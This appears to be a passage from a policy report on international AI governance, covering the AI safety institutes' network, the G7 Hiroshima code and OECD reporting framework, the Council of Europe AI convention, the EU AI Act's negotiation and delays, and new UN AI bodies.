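Involving only two institutes made it easier to get developers to agree to testing. Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntarily given the two institutes early access, and each additional government with access to an unreleased model is another possible source of leaks. A company might trust two institutes with proven technical staff but refuse ten. Deeper joint testing by the whole network is therefore probably held back more by developers' reluctance than by any member's veto.

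Pairs of institutes also continue work that the network begins. In June 2026, Singapore and South Korea published *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, which examines how agents mishandle sensitive information during 12 routine tasks, such as helping a new employee get started. The study grew out of a problem that testers noticed in the 2025 agent test. The two institutes could choose their own subject and timetable, and the other eight can use the results without having funded the study.

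### Acting without everyone's consent

Underdal's law applies when a group must agree on a single measure. The network's tests work differently, because each institute uses its own staff and budget and decides for itself whether to join. If one stays out, the others lose its expertise but can still proceed. As with other safety research, free-riding does little damage. The members do need near-consensus to issue a common name or guidance document, and those are the outputs that avoid the hardest questions.

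The same arrangement leaves the network without the power to require a company to submit a model, delay a release or report an incident, or to make a member accept another member's results. When the network published the February 2025 tests, it warned readers not to treat them as evidence that any system was unsafe or fit for release. The detailed reports do not show which model produced which score. These precautions made it easier for cautious governments to take part, but they also prevent customers and regulators from using the findings to choose between products.

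A regulator could still give the network's methods legal effect. If the EU AI Office adopted the common guidance for its own evaluations, developers that sell in Europe would have to take it seriously, regardless of the American center's view of regulation. Other members that want stronger promises have to make them outside the network. Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom signed the Paris Call of November 2026, which refers to the network, but the other six members did not.

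## The G7 Hiroshima process

The G7 consists of seven rich democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU also takes part in its meetings. China is not a member, but the seven countries account for 53 of the 89 notable models on Stanford HAI's list for 2025, 50 of them American. The group works by agreement, so one unwilling government can delay or weaken a text. In 2023 its members nevertheless wrote common guidance for AI developers in five months. They took another fifteen months to set up a way for developers to report what they were doing to follow it.

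### From a code to a reporting form

At their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, the G7 leaders told their ministers to develop an international framework for advanced AI. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, the leaders issued guiding principles and a more detailed code of conduct, both for organizations that develop advanced AI systems. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American advocacy group, gives most of the later dates.

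| Date | Step | Months after the launch |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | G7 leaders launch the process | 0 |
| 30 October 2023 | Leaders issue the principles and the code | 5 |
| 15 March 2024 | Ministers ask for tools to monitor the code | 10 |
| 9 July 2024 | Pilot of a reporting form begins | 14 |
| 7 February 2025 | Reporting framework opens | 21 |
| 22 April 2025 | First reports appear | 23 |
| 28 May 2026 | Version 2.0 replaces the first form | 36 |

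The G7 has no permanent staff, and its chair passes to another member each January. Italy took over from Japan in 2024, and in March the ministers gave the monitoring job to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly rich states. Businesses, universities and civil society groups helped draft a questionnaire. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) records that 20 organizations in 10 countries, including AI developers, start-ups and auditing firms, tested it until 6 September. The OECD then compared the draft with other reporting schemes so that companies would not have to answer the same questions twice. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the governments finalized the questions at the end of 2024.

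No single government seems to have caused the delay. The G7 governments had to find someone to do the work, and the OECD had to consult the companies because nobody could make them report. The code had been easier to write because it placed no duties on governments. The leaders let each jurisdiction apply it in its own way, so the EU could continue with a binding AI law while the United States relied on voluntary commitments.

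### Eleven actions

The code sets out 11 actions for developers:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including before release.
2. Look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release.
3. Publish what each advanced system can and cannot do.
4. Share information and report incidents to governments, other companies and researchers.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governing AI and managing its risks.
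6. Invest in security controls.
7. Help users to recognize AI-generated content, for example through watermarks.
8. Give priority to research on safety and on risks to society.
9. Use AI to address global problems such as climate change and disease.
10. Support international technical standards.
11. Protect personal data and intellectual property in the material fed into AI systems.

The G7 code sets no deadlines for its actions and does not define a level of risk that would be too high. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments almost seven months later went further and promised not to deploy a model whose risks they could not contain. In July 2023 seven of the largest American developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had already made eight promises to the White House that covered most of what is in the G7 code. The American government could therefore accept the code without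 asking its companies for much more.

### What a report contains

A company reports by filling in a form on the OECD's website. The form has seven sections, which the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* lists as risk evaluation, risk management and security, transparency, internal governance and incidents, labeling of AI content, safety research, and benefits to society. The OECD publishes the completed reports, accepts new ones at any time and invites companies to update theirs every year.

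Nobody outside the company has to check the answers. The Japanese ministry describes the framework as a way for developers to confirm and report their own compliance. A company may mention that it hires outside auditors, but the OECD does not require an audit and describes no procedure for correcting a false answer.

The OECD had received 19 reports by April 2025 and 25 by May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which are among the leading frontier developers, all reported in the first wave. CAIDP's list of the first reporters also included seven Japanese companies and a South Korean school, Fayston Preparatory School, but not Meta, Amazon, xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer. By December 2025, according to the University of Tokyo's *AI ガバナンスと透明性レポートの実践に向けて* (2026), 24 organizations in eight countries had published reports, with more in Japan than in any other country.

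In September 2025 the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an analysis of the first 20 reports. It found that practice varied with a company's size and customers. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, meaning abilities that would trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology companies paid more attention to risks to society as a whole, while smaller organizations looked mainly at their own sector. Companies serving consumers often published documentation, while those selling to other businesses mostly disclosed information in contracts. Most organizations told users when they were dealing with AI, but only a few large ones had made much progress with watermarks and similar tools.

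These findings describe what companies reported about themselves. The OECD also concluded that investment in safety research was growing, but this was the first round of reports, so there was no earlier round to compare it with and the conclusion relies on the companies' own statements. Still, the reports make it easier for journalists, customers and researchers to notice when a company's actions contradict what it reported.

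There is modest evidence that reporting changed what companies did. In the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, several participants said that writing the report clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. Others submitted reports to signal support for international norms, prepare for regulation or reassure clients. The benefit was probably largest for organizations without a developed safety policy, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had one.

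The participants strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, arguing that it would penalize honest companies and discourage others from taking part. This is a fair worry, because a company that admits a weakness would look worse than one that hides it. But without comparison, careful companies gain little advantage over careless ones, and the OECD concedes that the first reports were sometimes hard to compare.

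### Friends without duties

The G7 widened its coverage through a larger group of supporters, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which Prime Minister Fumio Kishida of Japan launched in May 2024. According to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*, it began with more than 49 countries and regions. By October 2025 it had 57 countries and the EU. By August 2026 it had 69 countries and the EU, according to government figures reported by 春夏冬 (2026) in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*.

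A government joins the Friends Group by supporting "the spirit" of the process, according to *Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. It does not have to pass a law, test a model or persuade any company to report. Members meet online and in person to exchange information. The May 2025 member list included all the G7 countries, India, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Viet Nam, but not China.

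Companies and international organizations can join a parallel Partners' Community, which Japan announced in February 2025 with 16 founding members. It had 52 by October 2026. Partners help governments in the Friends Group understand and apply the process, and encourage developers to report. The partners include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, the World Bank and CAIDP, one of the framework's critics.

In March 2026 the two groups adopted an action plan for the following year, in which every item is voluntary. *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists workshops on the reporting framework, seminars on governance, and a study by Japan, Singapore and Fayston Preparatory School of how the framework fits with national ones. The study could help companies if it led several governments to accept the same report. A developer would then save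 work by filing it, and governments could offer an incentive that they now lack.

The founders of the Montreal Protocol also wrote a text in a small group and admitted other countries later, but those countries had to cut CFCs. Members of the G7's Friends Group accept a finished text that doesn't require them to do anything. The G7 lost no depth by admitting them, much as one would expect from Gilligan's argument about separate commitments, although in Gilligan's example the reluctant state does commit to something. The number of countries involved has grown tenfold since 2023, but at the end of 2025 about fifty members of the Friends Group still had no organization that had reported.

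### A simpler form

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the form on 28 May 2026, nearly sixteen months after the first version opened. It has the same seven sections, but companies now choose many answers from a list instead of writing them. The form also separates companies that build models from those that build applications or only use AI, so that each can focus on the relevant questions. It covers newer technology such as AI agents and links to an OECD catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI.

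The first participants had asked for much of this, including preset answers, clearer guidance and separate tracks for different kinds of company. The OECD (2026) wanted above all to attract small and medium-sized firms. Its deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, said that broad reporting would help AI spread across industries.

More than fifty organizations pledged to use the new form, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere. Many small French companies and the Paris transport operator RATP also pledged, which fits a launch in Paris under a French presidency. Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI were not on the list, though they could still report without having pledged. Google and Anthropic had both reported under version 1.0, and if they stayed out, the framework would lose two of its most important reporters.

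By 2 October 2026, a month after the cut-off for the OECD's next review, 31 organizations had published reports under version 2.0. 春夏冬 compares this with the 19 reports of the first wave, but 25 organizations had reported on the old form by the time the new one replaced it, so the gain so far is six. Seven Japanese companies reported in both the first wave and the new round, so the growth came from other countries.

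*Unmitigated?* (2026), an analysis of the safeguards that large companies report, cites reviewers who found the first reports vague, inconsistent in scope and difficult to compare or verify. It accepts that version 2.0 of the form is an improvement, but points out that the form still does not ask which AI risks an organization faces or which safeguard addresses which risk. A company could therefore describe its risk management at length without naming any risks. The American standards agency NIST divides AI risk management into 72 subcategories of practice, and reports that followed a fixed list of that kind would be easier to compare.

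CAIDP welcomed the process as progress but told the G7 in June 2025 that voluntary commitments could not give people the legal protection they needed. It asked governments to turn the principles into enforceable law, ban some uses of AI and require developers to shut down systems that escape human control. The OECD answers that open reporting supplements regulation, and it hopes disclosure will become normal before any law requires it. That could happen, since companies often dislike being the only one in their field not disclosing, but Meta and xAI do not yet seem to feel much pressure.

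It is hard to judge from numbers alone whether simplification made the reports shallower. An answer chosen from a list contains less detail than a good paragraph, but it is more useful than an evasive one, and readers can compare it with other companies' answers. Attracting small firms does not require leaving out the link between risks and safeguards. The form already sorts companies by role, so the OECD could ask model developers about that link without changing the questions for small firms. This change would not need agreement from the 69 countries in the Friends Group, but it would need support from the G7 governments and continued cooperation from companies, which can stop reporting at any time.

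### What the G7 agreed in 2026

France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and the leaders' summit took place in Évian-les-Bains from 15 to 17 June. The digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May to prepare for it. In their declaration (G7, 2026), they praised the revised reporting framework and promised discussions on how to compare methods of assessing AI risk. They named the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and radiological weapons as dangers, but said they would take a "pro-innovation approach" to them.

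American reluctance changed one part of that text. According to Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026), the environmental effect of AI was a main point of dispute with the United States, and the final declaration covered only energy consumption. The French minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said that Washington did not initially accept that the subject needed discussing. France got the problem mentioned but secured no commitment to address it.

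The evidence on safety is weaker. The G7 launched the Hiroshima process to promote "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, but the ministers in Paris wrote "secure, responsible and trustworthy". "Safe" had already been dropped from the New Delhi declaration and the name of the institutes' network. American pressure is a likely reason, but not the only possible one.

At Évian, the G7 leaders put their main text on advanced AI in an economic statement, *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026). They asked finance ministers and central bankers to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI with supervisors and companies. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information and identify good practices, and encouraged more contact between cybersecurity agencies. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the statement, which does not mention testing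 models before release or the Hiroshima code.

Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, takes a more favorable view, arguing that the substance of the digital commitments made up for their small number. Bitter quotes the leaders' agreement on data sharing, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. But agreeing on the need for common standards still left the work of writing them, which the safety institutes found difficult.

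The Évian summit went better than the 2025 summit in Canada. *Six takeaways from the G7 summit in Évian* (Bertuzzi, Liboreiro and Vakulina, 2026) counts nine joint statements, whereas Canada had issued a chair's summary instead after President Trump left early. But the US government had affected the other members' access to AI more by acting alone than the summit did. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using the company's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic could comply only by shutting them off for everyone. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed the need to "build out and diversify".

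The leaders discussed the problem over lunch on the last day with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several smaller companies. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) describes talks on a "trusted partners" scheme that would give chosen countries or companies access to restricted American models. Such a scheme could make a G7 agreement deeper, because the United States could offer access to governments that accept common safeguards. The United States could also use access to reward loyalty on unrelated matters, and the other six members would have little say in the terms.

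The digital ministers met again online on 20 October, with the United States taking part, and France issued a chair's statement on frontier models. It named loss of control as a risk, which the May declaration had not done, and recorded a discussion of what developers could do at every stage, including before release. France may have had more freedom over the wording because a chair's statement does not commit each government in the way a joint declaration does. The ministers may also have become more worried since May.

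In the October statement, France raised the option of a high-level group to coordinate the G7's response to serious developments in AI. Four G7 groups, under the digital, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs officials, already deal with parts of the subject. The ministers did not decide whether to create the new group. The United States, which resisted parts of the Paris text, takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and will set the agenda for the next round.

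## Two binding texts: the Council of Europe convention and the EU AI Act

The summit declarations and the G7 code create no legal duties, but two European texts from the same years do. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, wrote a treaty on AI that countries on other continents can also join. The European Union, a separate body whose 27 members all belong to the Council of Europe, wrote a law called the AI Act. The treaty's drafters needed terms that governments would accept voluntarily, whereas EU ministers could pass the AI Act over a member government's objection. Both texts received final approval in May 2024, four days apart, but only the AI Act is in force.

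| | Council of Europe convention | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start of negotiation | April 2022 | April 2021 |
| Agreed text | March 2024, after 23 months | December 2023, after nearly 32 months |
| Entry into force | Still waiting for four more ratifications | 1 August 2024, with duties starting in stages |
| Private companies | Each party chooses how to deal with them | The law binds them directly |
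| National security | Outside the treaty | Outside the law |

### A treaty open to other continents

The Council of Europe began studying a possible treaty in 2019, and its drafting committee first met in April 2022. The Council lists eleven non-member governments that took part, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Australia. The EU also took part, but China and India did not. Only member states could vote, but *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) concludes from interviews that the United States and the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, dominated the talks.

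The longest delay came from the EU, not from the United States, which wanted the weaker text on the main disputed point. The Commission did not want a treaty to conflict with the AI Act, which EU lawmakers were still debating, so its officials deliberately slowed the talks until the EU's governments gave them a mandate in November 2022. Serious bargaining began in spring 2023 and took about a year.

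### The dispute over private companies

The first two drafts covered AI activities by both public bodies and private companies, and gave individuals specific rights, such as the right to have a human review a decision. In June 2023, *EU's AI ambitions at risk*, a report by the news site Euractiv, described an American-led push to leave companies out. The July 2023 draft dropped the direct coverage of companies and most of the specific rights. The delegations' positions are still confidential, so nobody can document exactly who caused each change (Stoyanova 2025, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). But Hoxtell's interviews and press reports from the time give the same account of the American position.

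The United States wanted the treaty to cover companies only in countries that opted in, while the EU wanted it to cover them everywhere except in countries that opted out. American officials had a domestic reason for their position, since Congress had not passed a general AI law and President Biden's executive order on AI applied mostly to federal agencies. According to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies.

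The compromise is in Article 3 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024). Every party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts" and declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles and duties or by taking "other appropriate measures". Hoxtell treats this as a victory for the opt-in, although the Commission secured the requirement to declare a choice.

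The treaty requires every party to address the conduct of its companies, either by applying the treaty's duties to them or by taking other measures. Stoyanova finds the two choices hard to tell apart in practice, because the treaty's official commentary accepts voluntary measures. A government could probably meet its obligation by encouraging companies to follow something like the G7 code. So far, Norway has chosen to apply the treaty's duties to companies, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures.

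The Icelandic lawmaker Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir complained in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that a closed drafting group had agreed on the treaty's scope at the very end, which left the full committee no time for real debate. She called the treatment of companies "a significant loophole" and proposed eleven amendments, including protection for whistleblowers. None of the amendments appears in the treaty that ministers adopted a month later, on 17 May 2024.

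### Two reluctant parties, one text

The United States and the EU disagreed over whether the treaty should cover national security. American negotiators wanted it to, partly so that governments with poor human rights records could not join without accepting limits on their security uses of AI, and partly so that democracies would not exempt themselves. The EU's governments had just insisted on excluding national security from the AI Act and gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. The Americans gave way, and the treaty does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that these activities respect international law. It excludes national defense entirely.

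The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies, and the United States wanted it to cover security agencies. The treaty does neither in full, so it is weaker overall than either of them wanted. Underdal's law usually describes an agreement limited by its one least enthusiastic state, but here each side was reluctant on a different issue and got its way on that issue. Negotiators could have traded one concession for the other, but they probably did not because neither side was free to move, with Congress undecided and the EU's governments firm.

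Many European governments did not mind a modest text. Hoxtell names Germany, France, Spain and several others among those that preferred wide membership to an ambitious treaty that few countries would join. The AI Act would bind companies in the EU regardless of the treaty, so these governments lost little from a weak one.

The treaty also has limited reach over frontier models. It does not apply to research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer could therefore train a dangerous model and keep it in the laboratory without coming under the treaty. Parties must require testing before a system's first use, but only "where appropriate", and the treaty sets no threshold for unacceptable risk.

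### One ratification in two years

Nine states and the EU signed the convention in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. Eunews (2024) presented the treaty as following on from the AI Act, which had taken effect a month earlier. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 20 states and the EU as signatories as of 23 October 2026. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, during the Paris summit. Ten of the thirty negotiating states outside the EU have not signed, including Australia, Mexico and Türkiye.

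Only the EU has ratified the treaty. The Commission proposed ratification in June 2025, and the European Parliament consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU completed ratification on 15 May 2026, twenty months after signing.

The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU has made this threshold harder to reach. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) says that only the Union should join, because the treaty overlaps heavily with EU law. The EU's 27 members, all of which belong to the Council of Europe, will therefore not ratify separately, and the Union itself is not a member state of the Council of Europe. The three ratifications must come from the Council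 of Europe's other 19 members, 15 of which have signed. Even if four states ratified in December 2026, the treaty could not take effect before 1 April 2027. By contrast, the landmine treaty took effect fifteen months after signature.

The EU's decision may also lead to a dispute over votes. The parties must agree on their rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty taking effect, so any party could block the 27 votes the EU wants. If that happens, the decision calls for the Commission to propose that EU members join in their own right.

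Ratification changes little inside the EU, which will carry out the treaty exclusively through the AI Act and its other laws. The EU can therefore comply fully without doing anything new. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned that full compliance may only mean a treaty requires little change. The treaty could require more of governments without an AI law, such as those of several small signatories. They would have to give people a way to complain about AI decisions, set up independent oversight and, within two years, report on their measures.

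### What the American signature was worth

The main benefit of the concession over companies was an American signature, which the Biden administration gave four months before leaving office. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* had warned that it was hard to see the US Senate ratifying any major new human rights treaty. Ratification requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so it would have been difficult whoever won the 2024 election. President Trump then rescinded the executive order that American negotiators had based their position on. In October 2026, the United States was still listed as a signatory but had not ratified.

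The countries that have signed the convention, counting the EU's members, account for 53 of the 89 notable models on Stanford HAI's list for 2025. The EU, the only party to have ratified, accounts for one. The other four governments that threatened to stay out have also signed but not ratified. The concession has therefore led to wide coverage on paper but no legal duties for any leading developer.

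Defenders of the compromise can argue that a signature keeps a place open for a future American government. Many of the treaty's supporters also wanted it to become a global standard, and it could hardly do so without the largest AI power. But campaign groups had proposed another way to accommodate the United States in a letter to Secretary of State Antony Blinken, asking Washington to take an exception for itself and leave the other countries' safeguards alone. The final text forbids almost all reservations but offers every party the lighter option. A government that might have accepted a duty to regulate companies can now decline it without standing out.

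The lighter option will be difficult to remove later, because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, and one government could block the change. The ozone protocol, by contrast, lets two-thirds of the parties tighten its limits for everyone. The Council of Europe's best chance of a stronger rule is probably a separate protocol for willing countries, since the treaty's preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues.

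### Three governments against rules for foundation models

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, had no rules for models like GPT-4. It classified AI systems by use, banning a few practices and placing strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the following June the European Parliament voted to add duties for foundation models, which are general models that other companies build applications on.

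France, Germany and Italy objected in November 2023, when negotiations between the Parliament and the member governments were nearly finished. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead. GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag* reports that developers would have had to publish information about their safety tests, but would have faced no penalties at first for withholding it. Companies including Apple, Google and SAP supported the plan, which angered members of the Parliament. France and Germany also had their own young developers to protect, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha.

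The three governments could not block the law by themselves, because under EU law a blocking minority must include at least four governments. They had enough population to block it. Together they have about 47% of the EU's people, so the other 24 governments, with about 53%, would have fallen short of the 65% that a qualified majority otherwise needs. Any fourth government, even Malta's, could have completed the blocking minority by voting against the text or abstaining, because only votes in favor count toward a qualified majority.

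The other governments therefore had reason to compromise before anyone voted. They would also have needed the three largest member states to enforce the law. The European elections in June 2024 gave all sides a deadline. The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, after three days of talks, and ambassadors from all 27 member states approved it in February 2024. As in the environmental regimes that Hovi and Sprinz studied, governments that could outvote a partner preferred to win its agreement.

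The deal divided general-purpose models into two tiers. All developers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data, though open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. In late 2023 that threshold probably covered only the largest American models, so Mistral initially avoided the additional duties.

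France, Germany and Italy got a high threshold and a role for codes of practice in the AI Act, but the compromise was stricter than they had proposed and included penalties. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the Council of Europe negotiations in Strasbourg, the United States got most of what it wanted on how the convention would apply to companies.

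The voting rule explains only part of the difference. The United States had no vote in the treaty talks. It had influence because it could refuse to join, which would have left the treaty without the most important AI industry. France would have been bound by the EU law even if it had lost the vote, and it was not going to leave the EU over foundation models. A majority rule gives willing states power over a reluctant one mainly when leaving has serious consequences, which is true of few AI agreements outside the EU.

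### The code and the companies that refused it

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The AI Act describes them in general terms and leaves the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with about a thousand participants from companies, universities and campaign groups. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late and about three weeks before the duties began.

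The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It asks a developer to write a safety framework, decide in advance which risks it will accept, and assess four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Sixteen companies made similar promises in Seoul, but under the AI Act a regulator can demand to see the framework and take action if a developer ignores the law.

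Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included no Chinese developers.

Meta refused to sign the code, but it must still obey the AI Act and show the Commission by other means that it does. By contrast, a company that stayed out of the Seoul commitments had promised nothing. The code gives signatories a simpler way to prove compliance but does not determine who the Act covers, so one company's refusal cannot lower the legal standard for the others. There is little evidence yet of how strictly the Commission will use its power to fine developers, which it gained in August 2026.

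### A law that its makers slowed down

The high-risk rules were due to apply later, on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and a year after that for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates. Standards bodies fell behind in writing the technical standards that companies needed, and the French and German governments publicly supported a delay. The Commission proposed one in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package.

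Negotiators from the Parliament and the Council soon agreed on new dates but not on the rest. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reports that one round broke down over AI in products such as medical devices and toys, because the Parliament wanted to move these under separate product laws. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the Parliament, complained that European companies that had prepared for the law now faced chaos.

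The amendment to the EU AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It delayed the rules for high-risk uses by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products by twelve months, to 2 August 2028. The first group of rules will therefore apply almost four years after the December 2023 agreement and more than six and a half years after the Commission's proposal.

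This episode does not fit the idea that the most reluctant member sets the pace. The original dates would have stood if the talks had failed, so a single government opposed to the law could not have postponed it. The delay needed, and won, a qualified majority of governments and a majority in the Parliament. Many of the states that had passed the law had become less willing to apply it on time. Some of their reasons were practical, since companies would struggle to prove that they met standards that did not yet exist. The amendment left the duties for general-purpose models on schedule, so it slowed the rules on everyday uses of AI more than the rules on frontier safety.

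### How far the EU's market carries its rules

The AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released 38 of the 95 notable models on Stanford HAI's list for 2025, and all three sell in Europe and signed the code. The EU therefore has some legal authority over at least 40% of the models on the list, far more than if the Act covered only EU companies.

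The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this kind of influence the "Brussels effect". Companies often follow EU rules everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making two. How well this works for AI depends on the rule. A developer that tests a model for its ability to help build a biological weapon does so once, and any safeguard it builds into the model also benefits customers in Brazil or India. A ban on using AI to read employees' emotions at work is easy to apply in Europe alone, so it will probably change little elsewhere.

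Companies can also keep a product out of Europe. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its new image-and-text models from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment, though its main dispute at the time concerned data protection law. Few large AI companies would entirely give up the EU's roughly 450 million mostly well-off consumers. Delaying a release by some months costs a company much less, and European users then wait for the best models while their governments hear complaints about overregulation.

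The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes critics who argue that the EU's focus on rules may further weaken its AI industry and discourage investment. A small industry does not by itself reduce the EU's influence over foreign developers, because that influence depends on customers. But it makes European governments more anxious about falling behind, and that anxiety contributed to the resistance of 2023 and the postponement of 2026.

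Other governments have copied the EU AI Act less than its drafters hoped. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, sets stricter duties for "high-impact" systems, but its penalties are lighter than the EU's. Canada's AI bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The postponement of the EU's high-risk rules may slow imitation further, since countries considering similar rules can't yet see how they work in practice.

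Most of the EU AI Act's duties on a general-purpose model depend on its release in Europe. A developer in California can train a more capable model and use it inside the company, for example to speed up research, with little to report to Brussels. The US government can also keep a model out of Europe, as it did briefly with its June 2026 order against Anthropic. If it did so permanently, European regulators would have almost no authority over how the developer tested that model, although an accident with it could still harm people in Europe.

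## The United Nations: universal membership and the consensus rule

The United Nations has 193 member states, including every country with a frontier developer, so a UN agreement could have the widest coverage. But unlike EU governments, UN members have not agreed to obey laws passed by majority vote. Three UN forums deal with AI, and each has its own decision rule.

| Forum | Members | How it decides | Legal effect |
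|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | All 193 states | Majority vote, or two-thirds on important questions, though most texts pass without a vote | Recommendations |
| Security Council | 15 states | Nine votes in favor and no veto from China, France, Russia, the UK or the US | Can bind every UN member |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Nearly 130 states | Consensus | New protocols bind the states that accept them |

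### A panel and a dialogue

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text on technology, in which it decided to create two AI bodies. Delegates took another eleven months to agree on what the bodies would do, including several months of negotiation in New York, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The Assembly adopted the terms without a vote on 26 August 2025.

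Under the UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They write a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and can add shorter briefs as needed. Their reports should be useful to policymakers without telling them what to do. Governments appoint the members but have no power under the resolution to approve what they write. No more than two members may share a nationality, so the United States and China can together hold at most four seats, although their developers build most of the leading models.

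The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaign groups for up to two days a year. Safe AI systems are one of its seven topics, alongside skills shortages, human rights and open-source software. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. The resolution provided for only one formal result, a summary written by two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. No delegation has to approve the summary, so none can block it, but it doesn't commit anyone to anything.

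At the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, the co-chairs have to seek "common understandings" among governments on the priorities for AI governance. These are meant to inform a review of the Compact in the Assembly session that starts that September.

The delegates also narrowed the subject during the negotiations. An early draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) only noted that the Compact dealt with the non-military domain. The draft of 24 June 2025 said that the resolution did not cover military AI. By 17 July, the draft applied the limit to everything the Panel and the Dialogue do, and the Assembly kept that wording. The Panel can therefore study an AI agent that breaks into a company's servers, but not an army's use of the same model to choose targets.

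The United States let the resolution pass in 2025 but objected in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members. It demanded a recorded vote and called the Panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Assembly approved the 40 experts, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, by 117 votes to two. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against them. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote.

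Under a consensus rule, the American objection would have stopped the appointments. The United States can still make the Panel's work harder by withholding money, because the resolution funds the two bodies only from existing UN resources and voluntary contributions.

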